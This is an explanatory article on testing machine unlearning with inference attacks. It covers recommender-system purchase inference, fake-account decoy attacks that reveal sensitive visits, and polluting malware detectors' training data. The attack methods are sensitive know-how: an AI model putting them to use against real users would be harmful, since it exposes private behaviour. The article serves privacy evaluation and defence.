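# Testing machine unlearning with inference attacks

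## Unlearning, inference attacks and the before-and-after test

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training records from a trained machine learning model. It is needed when people withdraw consent to the use of their data, or when a developer finds out after training that some records were faulty or unlawfully collected. The removal is hard to check because nobody can look at a neural network's parameters and see whose data shaped them. One way to check is to take an attack from privacy research that detects the records in the original model, run the unlearning procedure, and try the attack again. Cao and Yang ran the first test of this kind in 2015, on a recommender system called LensKit.

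### What a record leaves behind

A model is a set of numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure computes from data. A record influences the model if training without it would have given different numbers. For example, suppose a clinic has five patients, aged 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90, and stores their average age, 54, to predict the next patient's age. If the clinic deletes the oldest patient's row from its spreadsheet, the model still predicts 54. Anyone who knows the other four ages can still recover the deleted age by multiplying 54 by five and subtracting the sum of the other ages, 180, to get 90.

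Removing the patient's influence is easy in this case. The clinic keeps the sum (270) and the count (5), so it can subtract 90 from the sum and 1 from the count, then divide to get 45, the average it would have had if the patient had never come. Cao's unlearning method generalises this approach. According to *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the method recasts a learning algorithm so that it depends on a small number of sums, and a record is then deleted by subtracting its share from each sum and updating the model.

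Deep neural networks have no such sum. Training computes the error on a batch of records, adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and starts the next batch from the adjusted parameters. An early record therefore shifts the starting point of every later step, and its effect mixes with those of later records. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) regard even defining one person's influence on the final parameters as an open research problem.

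The *forget set* holds the training records that someone wants removed, and the *retain set* holds the rest. *Held-out records* come from the same source but never entered training. The usual standard of comparison is a *retrained model*, which a developer trains from scratch without the forget set. Parameters start at random values and records arrive in random order, so retrained models differ from each other and the standard is a distribution of models.

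*Exact unlearning* fully meets that standard by producing the same result as retraining, or one with the same distribution. Formally, *U*(*A*(*D*), *D_f*) must have the same distribution as *A*(*D_r*), where *A* is the training algorithm, *D* the full dataset, *D_f* the forget set, *D_r* the retain set and *U* the unlearning procedure. Retraining satisfies this trivially. A method that takes less computation splits the training data into shards, trains a small model on each, and combines their predictions, so that a deletion request requires retraining on only one shard. This saves less computation when the forget set is spread over many shards, and each shard has to be large enough to train a decent model.

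*Approximate unlearning*, which Hayes and colleagues call inexact, adjusts the trained model instead of retraining it. Some methods add carefully chosen noise, and others compute a correction meant to cancel what the deleted records contributed. Usually there is no guarantee that the result matches a retrained model, but these methods cost less than retraining. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, cost more than $100 million, and no company will spend that much again for every deletion request.

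When an unlearning method has no guarantee, researchers have to test its results. They tend to compare how the unlearned model and a retrained one behave, and an inference attack is one way to do that. Measuring the distance between the two models' parameters works badly, partly because no one knows how small a distance is small enough. Two networks can also compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so their parameters can be far apart even though they behave identically. Even two properly done retraining runs produce different parameters.

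### The guessing game

A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given record was in its training data. It can work because models often have lower error on records they were trained on than on similar records they were not. The simplest attack labels a record a member if its error is below a chosen cut-off. A more careful attacker first trains *shadow models*, which stand in for the model under attack, on data the attacker chooses. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can learn how a model's behaviour differs between members and non-members.

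Researchers define success at this through a game between a tester and an attacker. Hayes and colleagues adapt it to unlearning as follows:

1. The tester draws a training set from some source of data, trains a model on it, chooses a forget set and runs the unlearning procedure.
2. The tester flips a fair coin. On heads the tester picks a record from the forget set, and on tails a held-out record from the same source.
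3. The attacker receives that record and the unlearned model. The attacker knows the source of the data, the training algorithm and the unlearning procedure, but not how the coin fell.
4. The attacker answers "removed" or "never used" and wins if the answer is right.

In the ordinary game there is no unlearning. The attacker receives the original model, and heads means any training record.

If the unlearning is exact and the forget set is a random sample of the training data, the model contains no more information about the removed record than about the held-out one, and even the best possible attacker guesses correctly only half the time. Accuracy reliably above half is a sign that the model retains some information about the removed record. However, that record need not look like an ordinary training record. An unlearning procedure that raises the model's error on the forget set can overshoot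 and leave the removed records with unusually high error, and an attacker who looks only for low error will miss them. For this reason, Hayes and colleagues want the attacker to compare models that learned and then unlearned the record with models that were never trained on it.

Membership inference determines whether a record was used, while other attacks recover its contents. A *reconstruction attack* rebuilds the record, as with the 90-year-old patient. *Attribute inference* fills in a hidden field, such as a diagnosis, for someone the attacker already knows other things about. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, contains worked examples of such inferences. In one, a company's reports give a total salary of €550,000 for six engineers and €480,000 for five of them,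 so a reader of both can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Another shows that membership in a dataset can itself be sensitive. A supposedly anonymous dataset comes from members of a rowing club, so anyone who can tell that Alex's data went into it learns that Alex belongs to the club.

An attribute inference can be correct without drawing on the person's data, as when one guesses that Connor likes green because "green is a popular colour". When nobody can trace how an inference came about, the EDPB proposes producing the output twice, once from the full dataset and once from a copy without the person's records, and trying the inference on both. If it works equally well on both, it comes from the population at large. For a model, this means comparing it with one retrained without those records. A correct guess about a hidden attribute is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that unlearning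 has failed. Membership inference is less exposed to this problem as long as the held-out records closely resemble the removed ones. It also infers only one bit of information, whether a record was in the training data, so it may detect a trace too faint to reconstruct a record from.

### Scoring an attack

An attack's *true positive rate* is the share of members that it labels as members, and its *false positive rate* is the share of non-members that it labels as members. In a test of unlearning, the removed records count as the members. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the true positive rate and the share of non-members that the attack labels correctly. It is less misleading than plain accuracy when the forget set is small, as it often is. With 100 removed and 9,900 held-out records, an attack that labels every record a non-member has 99% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, because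 it detects none of the removed records.

Most attacks give each record a score, and the tester chooses the cut-off above which a record is classed as a "member". A lower cut-off catches more members but raises more false alarms. AUC avoids the need to choose a cut-off. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off, and it equals the chance that a randomly picked member scores higher than a randomly picked non-member, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A value well below 0.5 is also a problem, because an attacker can reverse the predictions and do better than guessing.

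The invented counts below are for two attacks on the same unlearned model, each tried on 1,000 removed and 1,000 held-out records. Both attacks output only yes or no.

| | Broad attack | Narrow attack |
|---|---|---|
| Removed records labelled "member" | 520 | 41 |
| Held-out records labelled "member" | 480 | 1 |
| True positive rate | 52% | 4.1% |
| False positive rate | 48% | 0.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 52% | 52% |
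| AUC | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Share of "member" labels that are right | 52% | 98% |

The broad and narrow attacks both score 52%, with identical balanced accuracy and AUC. Reading that score as a sign that the unlearning went well is fair for the broad attack but not for the narrow one. Coin tosses would produce a gap of 40 or more between the two groups about one time in thirteen, so the broad attack's result is hardly distinguishable from luck. The narrow attack misses about 96% of the removed records, but 41 of the 42 records it labels as members are removed ones, so the average hides 41 people whom the attack has exposed. Luck would split the 42 labels roughly evenly between the groups, and the odds of 41 or more falling in the removed group are far below one in a billion.

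A tester can reveal such cases by reporting the true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that setting, random guessing would identify one in every thousand removed records, while the narrow attack would identify 41.

### The test in four steps

The before-and-after test puts these pieces in order.

1. Attack the original model, using the forget set and a group of held-out records. This is the *positive control*: it demonstrates that the attack does detect these records while they are still in the model.
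2. Run the unlearning procedure on the forget set.
3. Attack the unlearned model, with the same removed records and the same held-out ones. If the unlearning may have left a different kind of trace, the attacker has to refit the attack to look for it.
4. Run the attack on a retrained model and compare.

If the attack's balanced accuracy is 70% on the original model, 51% after unlearning and 50% on a model retrained without the records, unlearning has stopped the attack about as completely as retraining would. If accuracy after unlearning is 60% instead, a good part of the signal has survived. If the three figures are 52%, 51% and 50%, the test is close to worthless, because the attack could barely find the records in the original model. Even a convincing drop is limited evidence, since a better attack might still succeed.

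Comparing the attack's score with 50%, rather than with its score on a retrained model, is only safe when the removed and held-out records are alike. Suppose the forget set consists of every photograph that one person uploaded, most of them dark and blurred, while the held-out photographs come from other people. An attack could tell the two groups apart and score 56% even on a model trained on neither. A score of 56% after unlearning would then not be a sign of failure, and a score of exactly 50% would be slightly odd. The tester needs the retrained model to know which score to expect, but approximate unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining. Retraining is practical in a laboratory with small models, but much less so for a company whose model was very expensive to train.

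The attacker in this test sees one model at a time. Someone who holds both the original and the unlearned version can study the change between them. In the clinic example, an outsider who sees the average go from 54 over five patients to 45 over four can work out that the removed patient's value was 270 − 180 = 90, even though the removal was exact. An attack that succeeds using both versions therefore shows that the deletion revealed information about the deleted data, but not that the unlearning failed.

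### Erasure and anonymity in European law

Much of the interest in such tests comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 17 of the *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gives people the right to have an organisation erase personal data about them "without undue delay". The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for erasure, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and five exceptions, including freedom of expression and legal claims. The report draws on answers from 764 organisations. Regulators found that some of them anonymise data instead of deleting it, with mixed success, and in some cases had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. For back-up copies, the EDPB also advises organisations to verify erasure and be able to demonstrate it,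 and the same demand is easy to imagine for a model.

Article 17 covers personal data and does not mention trained models, so how it applies to a model depends largely on whether the model contains personal data. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB, which replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The board wrote that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to give it out, and that regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant "for any data subject", given the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

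The EDPB tells regulators to consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of an organisation's tests as evidence, and lists membership and attribute inference, model inversion and reconstruction among the attacks to try. It cautions that withstanding the best attacks publicly known at the time shows only that a model resists those attacks. Its opinion sets no pass mark and treats no single item on its list of evidence as conclusive. A model open to the public may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use.

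Anonymity and unlearning are separate questions, because a developer might remove one person's records perfectly from a model that still leaks everyone else's. The opinion mentions unlearning mainly as a safeguard. Developers can let people report that a model has memorised their data and explain how to reproduce the leak, then assess unlearning techniques against those reports. Reproducing the leak before unlearning serves as a positive control. If the training itself was unlawful, regulators can order the erasure of part or all of the dataset, or of the model itself, and may consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

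The EDPB returned to the subject in its draft anonymisation guidelines of July 2026. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the public consultation. The EDPB states that the guidelines do not interpret legal duties to erase original data, so they do not change how Article 17 is interpreted, but they are relevant to interpreting an attack's score. A technique can count as successful if it works against a single person in a large dataset. It does not count if it gets one salary right but the attacker cannot tell whose. By that reasoning, the narrow attack in the table matters far more than the broad one, even though their balanced accuracy is the same, because someone using the narrow attack knows which answers to trust.

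On the same day, the board adopted a second draft, on scraping the web for training data. According to the National Law Review's legal commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the board acknowledges in that draft that developers currently cannot easily make a model unlearn what it has learned.

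## The attack of Calandrino and colleagues on recommender systems

Cao and Yang tested deletion in LensKit with an attack that Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues had published four years earlier, in the 2011 paper *You Might Also Like*. The paper showed that someone who watches a website's public recommendations can sometimes work out what a particular customer has just bought.

### How a shop finds related items

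A recommender system suggests products, films or songs. Most such systems use *collaborative filtering*, which looks for patterns in what all users have bought or rated and ignores the products' descriptions. The item-to-item version finds, for each item, the other items that tend to have the same buyers. Linden, Smith and York (2003), in *Amazon.com Recommendations*, describe how Amazon did this with more than 29 million customers and several million products. For each product, the system goes through the customers who bought it, notes what else they bought, and computes a similarity score for each resulting pair. A common score is the cosine, which for plain purchase records is

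similarity(*i*, *j*) = *n_ij* / √(*n_i* × *n_j*)

where *n_ij* is the number of customers who bought both items, and *n_i* and *n_j* are the numbers who bought each. If 100 people bought a tent, 25 bought a camping stove and 20 bought both, the score is 20/50, or 0.4. Dividing by the items' popularity stops best-sellers from topping every list.

Shops publish the highest-scoring items under headings such as "Customers who bought this item also bought", and some sites publish the scores too. The lists contain only products, and each score can depend on thousands or millions of purchases. Earlier research on the privacy of recommenders had assumed that the attacker held the purchase records with the names removed. Calandrino and colleagues needed only the public lists, which they compared at different times. One customer's purchase cannot be seen in a single day's list, but it may account for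 part of the change from the day before.

### A purchase that moves several scores at once

The attacker starts from *auxiliary information*, items that the attacker already knows the target has. This information is often easy to find, because people review products under their own names, Amazon marks some reviews as verified purchases, and a Facebook profile may list favourite books. The attacker aims to use these items to discover one that the target has kept private.

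Suppose a bookshop has four customers. Ana owns a cookbook, a sailing manual and a chess guide, and has reviewed all three. Ben owns the cookbook and a thriller, Cleo owns the sailing manual, and Dev owns the chess guide and a divorce guide. During one week Ana buys the divorce guide and Cleo buys the thriller. The table shows how many customers own both books in each pair, before and after that week.

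| | Cookbook | Sailing manual | Chess guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce guide | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Thriller | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

Ana owns all three known books, so her purchase adds one to every count in the divorce guide's row. Cleo owns only one of them, so her purchase changes one count. An attacker who knows Ana's three books and sees only these totals can infer that she bought the divorce guide. The table of changes is called the *delta matrix*. Here its rows are +1, +1, +1 for the divorce guide and 0, +1, 0 for the thriller.

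Some sites publish covariances instead of counts. For purchases, the covariance of two items is the share of customers who have both, minus the product of the shares who have each. If a share *p* of the *N* customers have a known item, a customer who buys another item raises the covariance of the two by (1 − *p*)/*N* if she has the known item, and lowers it by *p*/*N* if she does not. Half of the bookshop's customers own each known book, so Ana's purchase raises all three covariances by 1/8. Cleo's purchase raises the thriller's covariance with the sailing manual by 1/8 and lowers the other two by the same amount. Obscure items help the attacker because the rise is close to 1/*N* for a known item that hardly anyone has, and close to zero for one that nearly everyone has. On a site with millions of users, even 1/*N* is tiny.

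The inference becomes less certain with more customers. Three strangers, each owning one of the known books, could produce the same row of ones by buying the divorce guide in the same week. Another customer might also own all three books, and then the attacker could not tell which of the two had bought the guide. Chen, Xie and Lakshmanan, in *Thwarting Passive Privacy Attacks in Collaborative Filtering* (2014), measure the risk as the share of people with all the known items who also have the suspected one after the update. That share is 100% if only Ana owns all three books, and 50% if one other customer owns them but did not buy the guide. The attack can also succeed when many people own the known books. If ten people own all three and all ten buy the guide, the attacker is right about every one of them.

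### Two versions of the attack

Most sites publish ordered lists without numbers. For these lists, the delta matrix records how far each candidate item has moved in each known item's list. The simplest scoring rule counts the lists in which the candidate has appeared or risen, and the attacker infers a purchase if the count reaches a threshold. Calandrino and colleagues refined the rule for each site to favor known items that are obscure or come from different genres. People who watch the first season of *The Office* tend to watch the second, so a film's rise in both seasons' lists is hardly better evidence that the target watched it than a rise in one.

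In the version of the attack for published covariances, a purchase may not affect all the covariances at once, because a site may update some pairs of items on Tuesday and others on Thursday. To handle these delays, the attacker can subtract each observation from the next, or record the first or largest change in each covariance within a set period. Before making an inference, the attacker checks which known items have risen in covariance with one another, a sign that the site has processed them for this user.

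The algorithm then computes two numbers for each candidate. The *support* is the number of processed known items whose covariance with the candidate has risen, and the *score* is the support divided by the number of processed known items. The algorithm makes an inference only if each number reaches its threshold. Suppose the attacker knows 30 items, the site has processed 24 of them, and covariance with the candidate has risen for 18 of those. The support is 18 and the score is 75%, which is enough at one of the researchers' settings, where the thresholds were a score of 70% and a support of just over half the known items. If the site had processed only four known items and covariance had risen for all four, the score would be 100%, but the support threshold would block the inference because four coincidences are weak evidence.

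### Results on real sites

Calandrino and colleagues reported *yield*, the number of inferences the attack makes, and *accuracy*, the share of those inferences that are right. This accuracy ignores purchases the attack misses, so it corresponds to the share of "member" labels that are right, not to balanced accuracy. Raising the thresholds gives fewer but more accurate inferences.

The attack worked best on Hunch, a site that asked users multiple-choice questions about themselves and published the covariance between every pair of answers. Five volunteers answered 20 questions each. The researchers treated 15 of each volunteer's answers as known and tried to infer the other five, for a total of only 25 secret answers. They also simulated nine users but dropped one after a data-collection error. The other eight answered 40 questions each, 30 known and 10 secret, choosing answers in the same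 proportions as real Hunch users. When the attack had to infer every secret answer of the simulated users, it got 78% right. When tuned for accuracy, it inferred a third of the test users' secret answers without a mistake.

The researchers compared the attack with a Bayesian predictor, which used Hunch's statistics to choose the answer most likely to go with the known ones. On the simulated users, with settings that again made the attack answer every question, the attack got 59 of the 80 secret answers right (73.75%) and the predictor got 27 (33.75%). The gap would probably be narrower for real people, because the simulated users appear to have chosen each answer independently. If so, their known answers held no clues to the secret ones, and the predictor had little useful information.

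The distinction between inference and prediction matters for deletion tests, because a prediction about a person can be correct without using that person's data. Calandrino and colleagues' attack does not work on a person who is missing from the database, no matter how many similar people are in it.

Hunch was also an unusually favourable target, and the other sites leaked less information. On Hunch, the attacker sent the user links to chosen questions, and the researchers assumed the user would answer them all at the same time.

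LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site with over a million members, published lists of 10 to 30 related books and updated them daily. The researchers followed three very active users, who each added 30 to 40 books a month, for four months. They assumed that an attacker knew 200 random books from each user's collection. The attack made 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or six at 90%. Many errors came from public library accounts, which held thousands of books. A library might own all of the target's known books, so its new acquisitions looked like the target's.

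On Last.fm, a music service with over 30 million monthly users, the researchers chose nine listeners and treated each one's 500 most-played tracks as known. They had expected monthly updates, but in six months the site updated its lists only once, after about four months and during a change to its algorithm. The update therefore mixed each person's listening with about four months of everyone else's. For one listener, the attack made 2,612 inferences, of which 557 (21.3%) were correct. At a stricter setting, its accuracy for the same listener was 70%, but it made only seven correct inferences.

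The Amazon trial produced no accuracy figure because the researchers could not see anyone's purchases. They selected 999 prolific reviewers, treated the items each had reviewed as known, and collected related-items lists daily for a month for those who were still active (539 by the end). The attack made 290,182 inferences, but only 787 were supported by five or more known items. The researchers describe three cases in which the customer later reviewed the inferred item. One was an older R&B album whose sales rank improved from over 70,000 to under 15,000 in a day. That same day, it entered the lists of two albums that a "Ms. Brown" had reviewed and rose in the list of a third, and she reviewed it within two months. These three selected cases show that the attack can work on Amazon, but not how often it does. Chen and colleagues credit it with over 90% accuracy there, but the 2011 experiment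 cannot support that figure.

To measure accuracy on a larger group, Calandrino and colleagues built a recommender much like Amazon's and ran it on the Netflix Prize dataset, which contains 100 million dated film ratings by 460,000 people. They drew 10,000 users at random and assumed that half of each user's ratings were public. They targeted the roughly 1,570 users with at least 100 public ratings. These users made about 1,510 ratings in July 2005, the month under attack. The researchers skipped days on which a user rated more than five films, because guessing popular titles would succeed too often on those days.

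When the attack made as many inferences as there were ratings, 22% were right. At 80% accuracy it correctly inferred 7.5% of the ratings, and at 90% accuracy it correctly inferred 4.5%, or about 68 of the 1,510. These figures are averages over ten random draws of users. A conventional predictor ranked the median inferred film outside its top 1,000 for that user, so the attack was not just inferring films that anyone would have guessed.

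Using only 10,000 users made the task easier. With all 460,000, most pairs of films (weighted by popularity) would have had dozens of simultaneous ratings on any day, and the researchers expected accurate inference to be difficult. Narayanan (2011), in a blog post also called *You Might Also Like*, wrote that outside Hunch the attack worked on only a small proportion of users, and that users of larger sites were much safer. He and his co-authors wanted to show that such inferences were possible, and did not claim that the sites had serious flaws. Because the attack works on so few users, a deletion test that relies on it may well miss a record that is still in the system. The attack is better suited to a small system or a target with unusual tastes.

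### Additions only, and only while watching

The attack detects additions that a user makes while the attacker is watching. If Ana's attacker had started a week late, her purchase of the divorce guide would already have been in the totals. The guide's row in the delta matrix would have contained only zeros unless other people's purchases changed it, just as if Ana had never bought the book. A tester checking a deletion therefore cannot use the attack on the system as it stands to show that an old record is detectable. To get a positive control, the tester has to observe the public outputs before and after the record is added.

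The attack also does not use removals. Calandrino and colleagues mention that a system may remove items from a user's record, but they considered this less common and left it out. Their Last.fm scoring rule used the lists in which a track had fallen, but only to judge whether the listener had added that track. In the bookshop example, if the shop deleted Ana's divorce guide and nothing else had changed, the guide's covariance with each of the three known books would fall by 1/8, the same amount by which it had risen. An attacker could look for such joint falls, but the 2011 experiments did not, so their accuracy figures apply only to additions.

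### Reaching earlier behaviour with fake users

An attacker who creates fake accounts can infer items that were in a target's record before the attack began. Calandrino and colleagues sketched such an attack on recommenders that find the *k* users most similar to a customer and suggest what those neighbours bought. The attacker creates *k* fake users and gives each of them the target's known items. Each fake user's nearest neighbours should then be the other fake users and the target, so any item the system recommends to a fake user must come from the target. They estimated that about eight known items would be enough in a system with hundreds of thousands of users, but they did not test the attack.

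In *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack*, Frey, Guerraoui and colleagues (2015) tested the attack on 100,000 film ratings by 943 people, with ten fake users per target. Even when the attacker knew half of the target's ratings, fewer than half of the inferences were right. The recommender compared two people only on the films both had rated, and all but 45 of the 943 had at least one perfect match among the others. These matches took the target's place among the fake users' neighbours.

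Hidano, Murakami and colleagues (2020), in *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques*, attacked a different kind of recommender, one based on *matrix factorisation*. This method describes every user and every item by a short list of numbers (30 in the experiments) and predicts a rating by multiplying the user's numbers by the item's and adding up the results. Hidano and colleagues point out that the 2011 attack cannot infer what a user did before the attacker started watching, and present theirs as the first that can, although the untested 2011 sketch had the same aim.

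The attack links a sensitive item to harmless "decoy" items and goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a sensitive item, such as a hospital, and a few decoys that the system rarely recommends.
2. The attacker creates fake users whose ratings will make the system treat the decoys as similar to the sensitive item.
3. The system retrains on all its data, including the fake ratings.
4. The attacker looks at the harmless part of a real user's recommendations. If it contains enough decoys, the attacker infers that the user rated the sensitive item highly at some time in the past.

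To choose the fake ratings, Hidano and colleagues minimise

Σ ‖*v_x* − *v\*_y*‖² + Σ ‖*v_x* − *v\*_x*‖² + *μ*‖*V\** − *V*‖²

where *v_x* is the list of numbers for sensitive item *x*, *v_y* the list for decoy *y*, and *V* the table of all items' numbers. An asterisk marks the values after retraining. The first sum, over all pairs of sensitive items and decoys, pulls the decoys towards the place where the sensitive items used to be. The second keeps the sensitive items there, because otherwise the system might give both groups low predicted ratings and recommend neither. The last term penalises changes to the whole table, and a larger *μ* makes the fake users harder to spot.

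They tested the attack on visits to 1,983 places in Manhattan by 1,722 users of Foursquare, a location-sharing service. The sensitive item was a hospital that 18 of them had visited, and the decoys were a restaurant, a music venue and a bus line. They added 86 fake users, equal to 5% of the real users, and flagged only people who received all three decoys. Everyone they flagged had visited the hospital, and they found half of the visitors. Picking users at random would have been right 1% of the time. In a second test, on film ratings by 814 people, the sensitive item was a film tagged "adultery" to which 20 people had given five stars. With 41 fake users and five decoys, 74.6% of the people flagged had given the film five stars, and the attack found 23.5% of those who had.

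A standard anomaly detector caught every fake account when the attacker did not try to hide them. With a higher *μ* in the Foursquare test, it caught about 43%. At that setting, the attack found 23.3% of the hospital's visitors, and 70.8% of the people it flagged had visited the hospital. The attacker also needs the system's item numbers or an estimate of them, and must see some of each target's recommendations, for instance because people share them on social media.

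Hidano and colleagues attacked only ratings that were still in the system. Their method can detect an old record without data from when it was added, so it would give a deletion test the positive control that the 2011 attack cannot. The result after deletion would be harder to interpret, because matrix factorisation recommends items by predicted taste. Someone whose other ratings resemble those of people who liked the film might receive the decoys even after a perfect deletion. The tester would have to compare the result with that of a system retrained on the same fake ratings but without the deleted rating.

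## Cao and Yang's deletion test on the LensKit recommender

In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang described a way to delete a rating from LensKit and checked the result with an attack by Calandrino and colleagues. LensKit is open-source software that runs several recommendation sites, including MovieLens for films and BookLens for books. By default, it recommends the items most similar to those a user has already rated, so a deleted rating could still affect its table of similarities between items.

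### Subtracting a rating from the sums

LensKit corrects the ratings before it compares films, because some users rate everything highly and some films get high ratings from nearly everyone. If user *i* gave film *k* the rating *r_ik*, the corrected rating is

*a_ik* = *r_ik* − *μ_i* − *η_k* + *g*

where *μ_i* is the user's average rating, *η_k* the film's average and *g* the average of all ratings in the system. A film that the user has not rated gets a corrected rating of zero. The similarity of two films is the cosine of their corrected ratings, with each sum running over the users:

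sim(*k*, *l*) = Σ *a_ik* *a_il* / √(Σ *a_ik*² × Σ *a_il*²)

To retrain without one rating, LensKit would have to go through all the users again for every pair of films. Cao and Yang avoid this by making it store three kinds of sums:

- *S_k* = Σ (*r_ik* − *μ_i*)
- *S_kk* = Σ (*r_ik* − *μ_i*)²
- *S_kl* = Σ (*r_ik* − *μ_i*)(*r_il* − *μ_i*)

LensKit also keeps the averages and the number of ratings behind each. With *d_k* standing for *η_k* − *g* and *N* for the number of users, multiplying out the cosine gives

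sim(*k*, *l*) = (*S_kl* − *d_l S_k* − *d_k S_l* + *N d_k d_l*) / √((*S_kk* − 2*d_k S_k* + *N d_k*²)(*S_ll* − 2*d_l S_l* + *N d_l*²))

The stored numbers are therefore enough to compute every similarity. To delete a rating, LensKit goes through four steps:

1. It updates the three averages from their stored counts. The user's new average, for example, is (*μ* × count − *r*) / (count − 1).
2. It subtracts the deleted rating's terms from the sums of the film concerned.
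3. For every other film the user has rated, it takes out the terms computed from the user's old average and puts in terms computed from the new one.
4. It recomputes the similarity of every pair of films.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. Suppose a user rates three films 5, 3 and 1. Her average is 3, so her ratings deviate from it by +2, 0 and −2. If she deletes the 5, her average drops to 2 and the other two deviations become +1 and −1. Her contribution to *S_kl* for those two films goes from 0 × (−2) = 0 to 1 × (−1) = −1, although she changed neither rating. Step 4 covers all pairs because the global average *g* appears in every similarity.

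Deletion gives the same result as retraining, for the same reason as in the clinic example. Subtracting the deleted rating's terms leaves the sums that retraining would compute from the remaining data, so the formula gives the same similarities. Cao and Yang make this argument for any learner that uses its data only through a fixed set of sums.

However, the paper's algebra has a gap. Most users have not rated most films, and a missing rating should count as zero, so the numerator should include only users who have rated both films, but Cao and Yang take every sum over all users. A simple fix is to also store, for each pair of films, the number of users who have rated both and the sum of those users' deviations for each film. The printed pseudocode also mistakenly assigns the updated value of *S_kk* to *S_k*. Comparing the running code with retraining is therefore worthwhile even when the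 proof is sound.

### The comparison with retraining

Cao and Yang measure *completeness*, the share of test inputs for which the unlearned system and a retrained one give the same output. A wrong output still counts if both systems give it. If training involves randomness, the unlearned system only has to match any one of the possible retrained systems.

Cao and Yang tested LensKit on public MovieLens ratings in three sizes. For each size they picked a rating at random, deleted it once by unlearning and once by retraining, and compared every user's recommendations and the full similarity tables. They did this ten times. The recommendations were always identical, and the differences in similarity were always below 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. They attribute these differences to rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

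| Ratings | Users | Films | Retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 4.2 s | 0.93 s |
| 1 million | 6,000 | 4,000 | 30 s | 6.1 s |
| 10 million | 72,000 | 10,000 | 4 min 56 s | 45 s |

Unlearning was only 4.5 to 6.6 times faster than retraining, although in theory the speedup should grow with the number of users. The gain was limited because most users rate few films, and retraining can skip the missing ratings.

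A difference of 10⁻⁶ is small compared with the effect of most ratings. In the largest dataset, a film has 1,000 ratings on average, so a single rating should shift its similarities by very roughly a thousandth. If the unlearning code had left the rating in the film's own sums, the comparison would almost certainly have exposed the error. An error in the global average would have been much harder to notice, because removing one of ten million ratings changes that average by less than 5 × 10⁻⁷.

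### What the all-zero matrices add

To carry out the attack, Cao and Yang saved LensKit's similarity table and one user's rating history, added a rating to the history, and computed the delta matrix, the table of changes in the similarities. They correctly inferred the added rating from that matrix and the saved history. When they launched the attack after unlearning, the delta matrices contained only zeros, so an attacker could infer nothing from them.

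These zeros are hard to reconcile with the rounding differences, since subtracting tables that differ by even 10⁻⁷ does not give exactly zero. Perhaps Cao and Yang rounded the similarities first, or their code ignored changes below some threshold. They do not explain the discrepancy or establish whether an attacker could learn anything from the rounding errors, which might depend on the value of the deleted rating.

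Even if the zeros are exact, they add little evidence. The delta matrix in this test is the difference between LensKit's table after unlearning and the table it would have if the rating had never been included. The comparison with retraining had already shown that these two tables are equal up to rounding, so subtracting one from the other gives zeros. The attack's only other input is the user's known history, so it had no information about the deleted rating, and a stronger attack on the same two tables would also have failed.

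The equality result is stronger than the failed attack. If the unlearned system and a retrained one have the same similarities and give the same recommendations, no attacker who sees only the unlearned system can do better than one who sees the retrained system. This holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet, while a failed attack shows only that one particular attack didn't work. As in the clinic example, the equality does not protect against someone who kept a copy of the earlier version.

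The successful attack before unlearning serves as a positive control, because it confirms that the similarity table contained enough information to identify the rating. If LensKit had deleted the rating from its database but left the similarities alone, the same attack would have recovered it. However, the conditions were very favourable, because the attacker had the complete table and nobody else's ratings changed between the two snapshots. On the real sites, the purchases of thousands of strangers had blurred the signal. Favourable conditions help a tester find leftover traces, but the paper describes the attack on only one user and gives no success rate.

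Cao and Yang also overstate how well the attack had worked before. They write that on LibraryThing it inferred six purchases per user with 90% accuracy "for over one million users". Calandrino and colleagues followed only three of the site's members, and describe their experiments on real sites as using a limited sample. Anyone who believed the figure of one million would expect the attack to work on almost any user of a large site, and would treat its failure as much stronger evidence than it is.

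### Removing polluted training data

Privacy was only one of Cao and Yang's reasons for unlearning. An attacker can also *pollute* a system by adding training records that make it perform badly, and the operator needs to remove them. To test the removal, the tester pollutes the system, measures the damage, unlearns the polluted records and checks whether performance recovers. The measured damage is the positive control. Cao and Yang tried this test on three detectors.

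| System | Polluted share of training data | Detection rate before pollution | After pollution | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zozzle (malicious JavaScript) | 10% | 93.1% | 37.8% | 93.1% |
| Spam filter for social networks | 1.75% | 99.1% | 17.6% | 98.5% |
| PJScan (malicious PDF files) | 28.2% | 81.5% | 46.2% | 81.5% |

Zozzle looks for code features that are more common in malware than in harmless scripts. Microsoft's Bing adopted its algorithm. Because the original was closed-source, Cao and Yang used an independent reimplementation, with 142,350 malware samples from Huawei and scripts from 10,000 popular websites. They polluted it with malicious samples that contained five features found in no harmless script. Zozzle treated these features as signs of malware and gave less weight to the genuine signs, so it missed most real malware.

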